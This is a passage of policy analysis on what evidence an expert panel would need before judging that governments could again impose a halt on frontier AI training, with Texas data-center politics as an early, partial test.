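Once the panel judges the window shut, it should look for evidence that a government can again impose lasting losses on frontier developers. The best evidence would be a binding limit on training that survived its first court challenge and its first serious attempt at repeal. A new legal power to stop training runs would count for less, as would panelists lowering their estimates of the shock needed for a halt. For a joint halt, the clearest sign would be the United States and China letting each other inspect large data centers. Another pause by a company or a fall in AI shares would not be enough, because neither would show that a government could act.

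Texas will provide an early, partial test. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and regulators will discuss them a week later. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office in January. If she imposes the data-center moratorium she promised and it survives the legislative session, the panel will have stronger evidence that politicians can resist industry pressure, but it won't show that they can stop training.

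If a government adopts a halt soon after the panel has declared the window shut, the panel should count its verdict as a mistake, unless it named in advance the change that made the halt possible. Otherwise it could explain away every wrong verdict by saying that the window had reopened.
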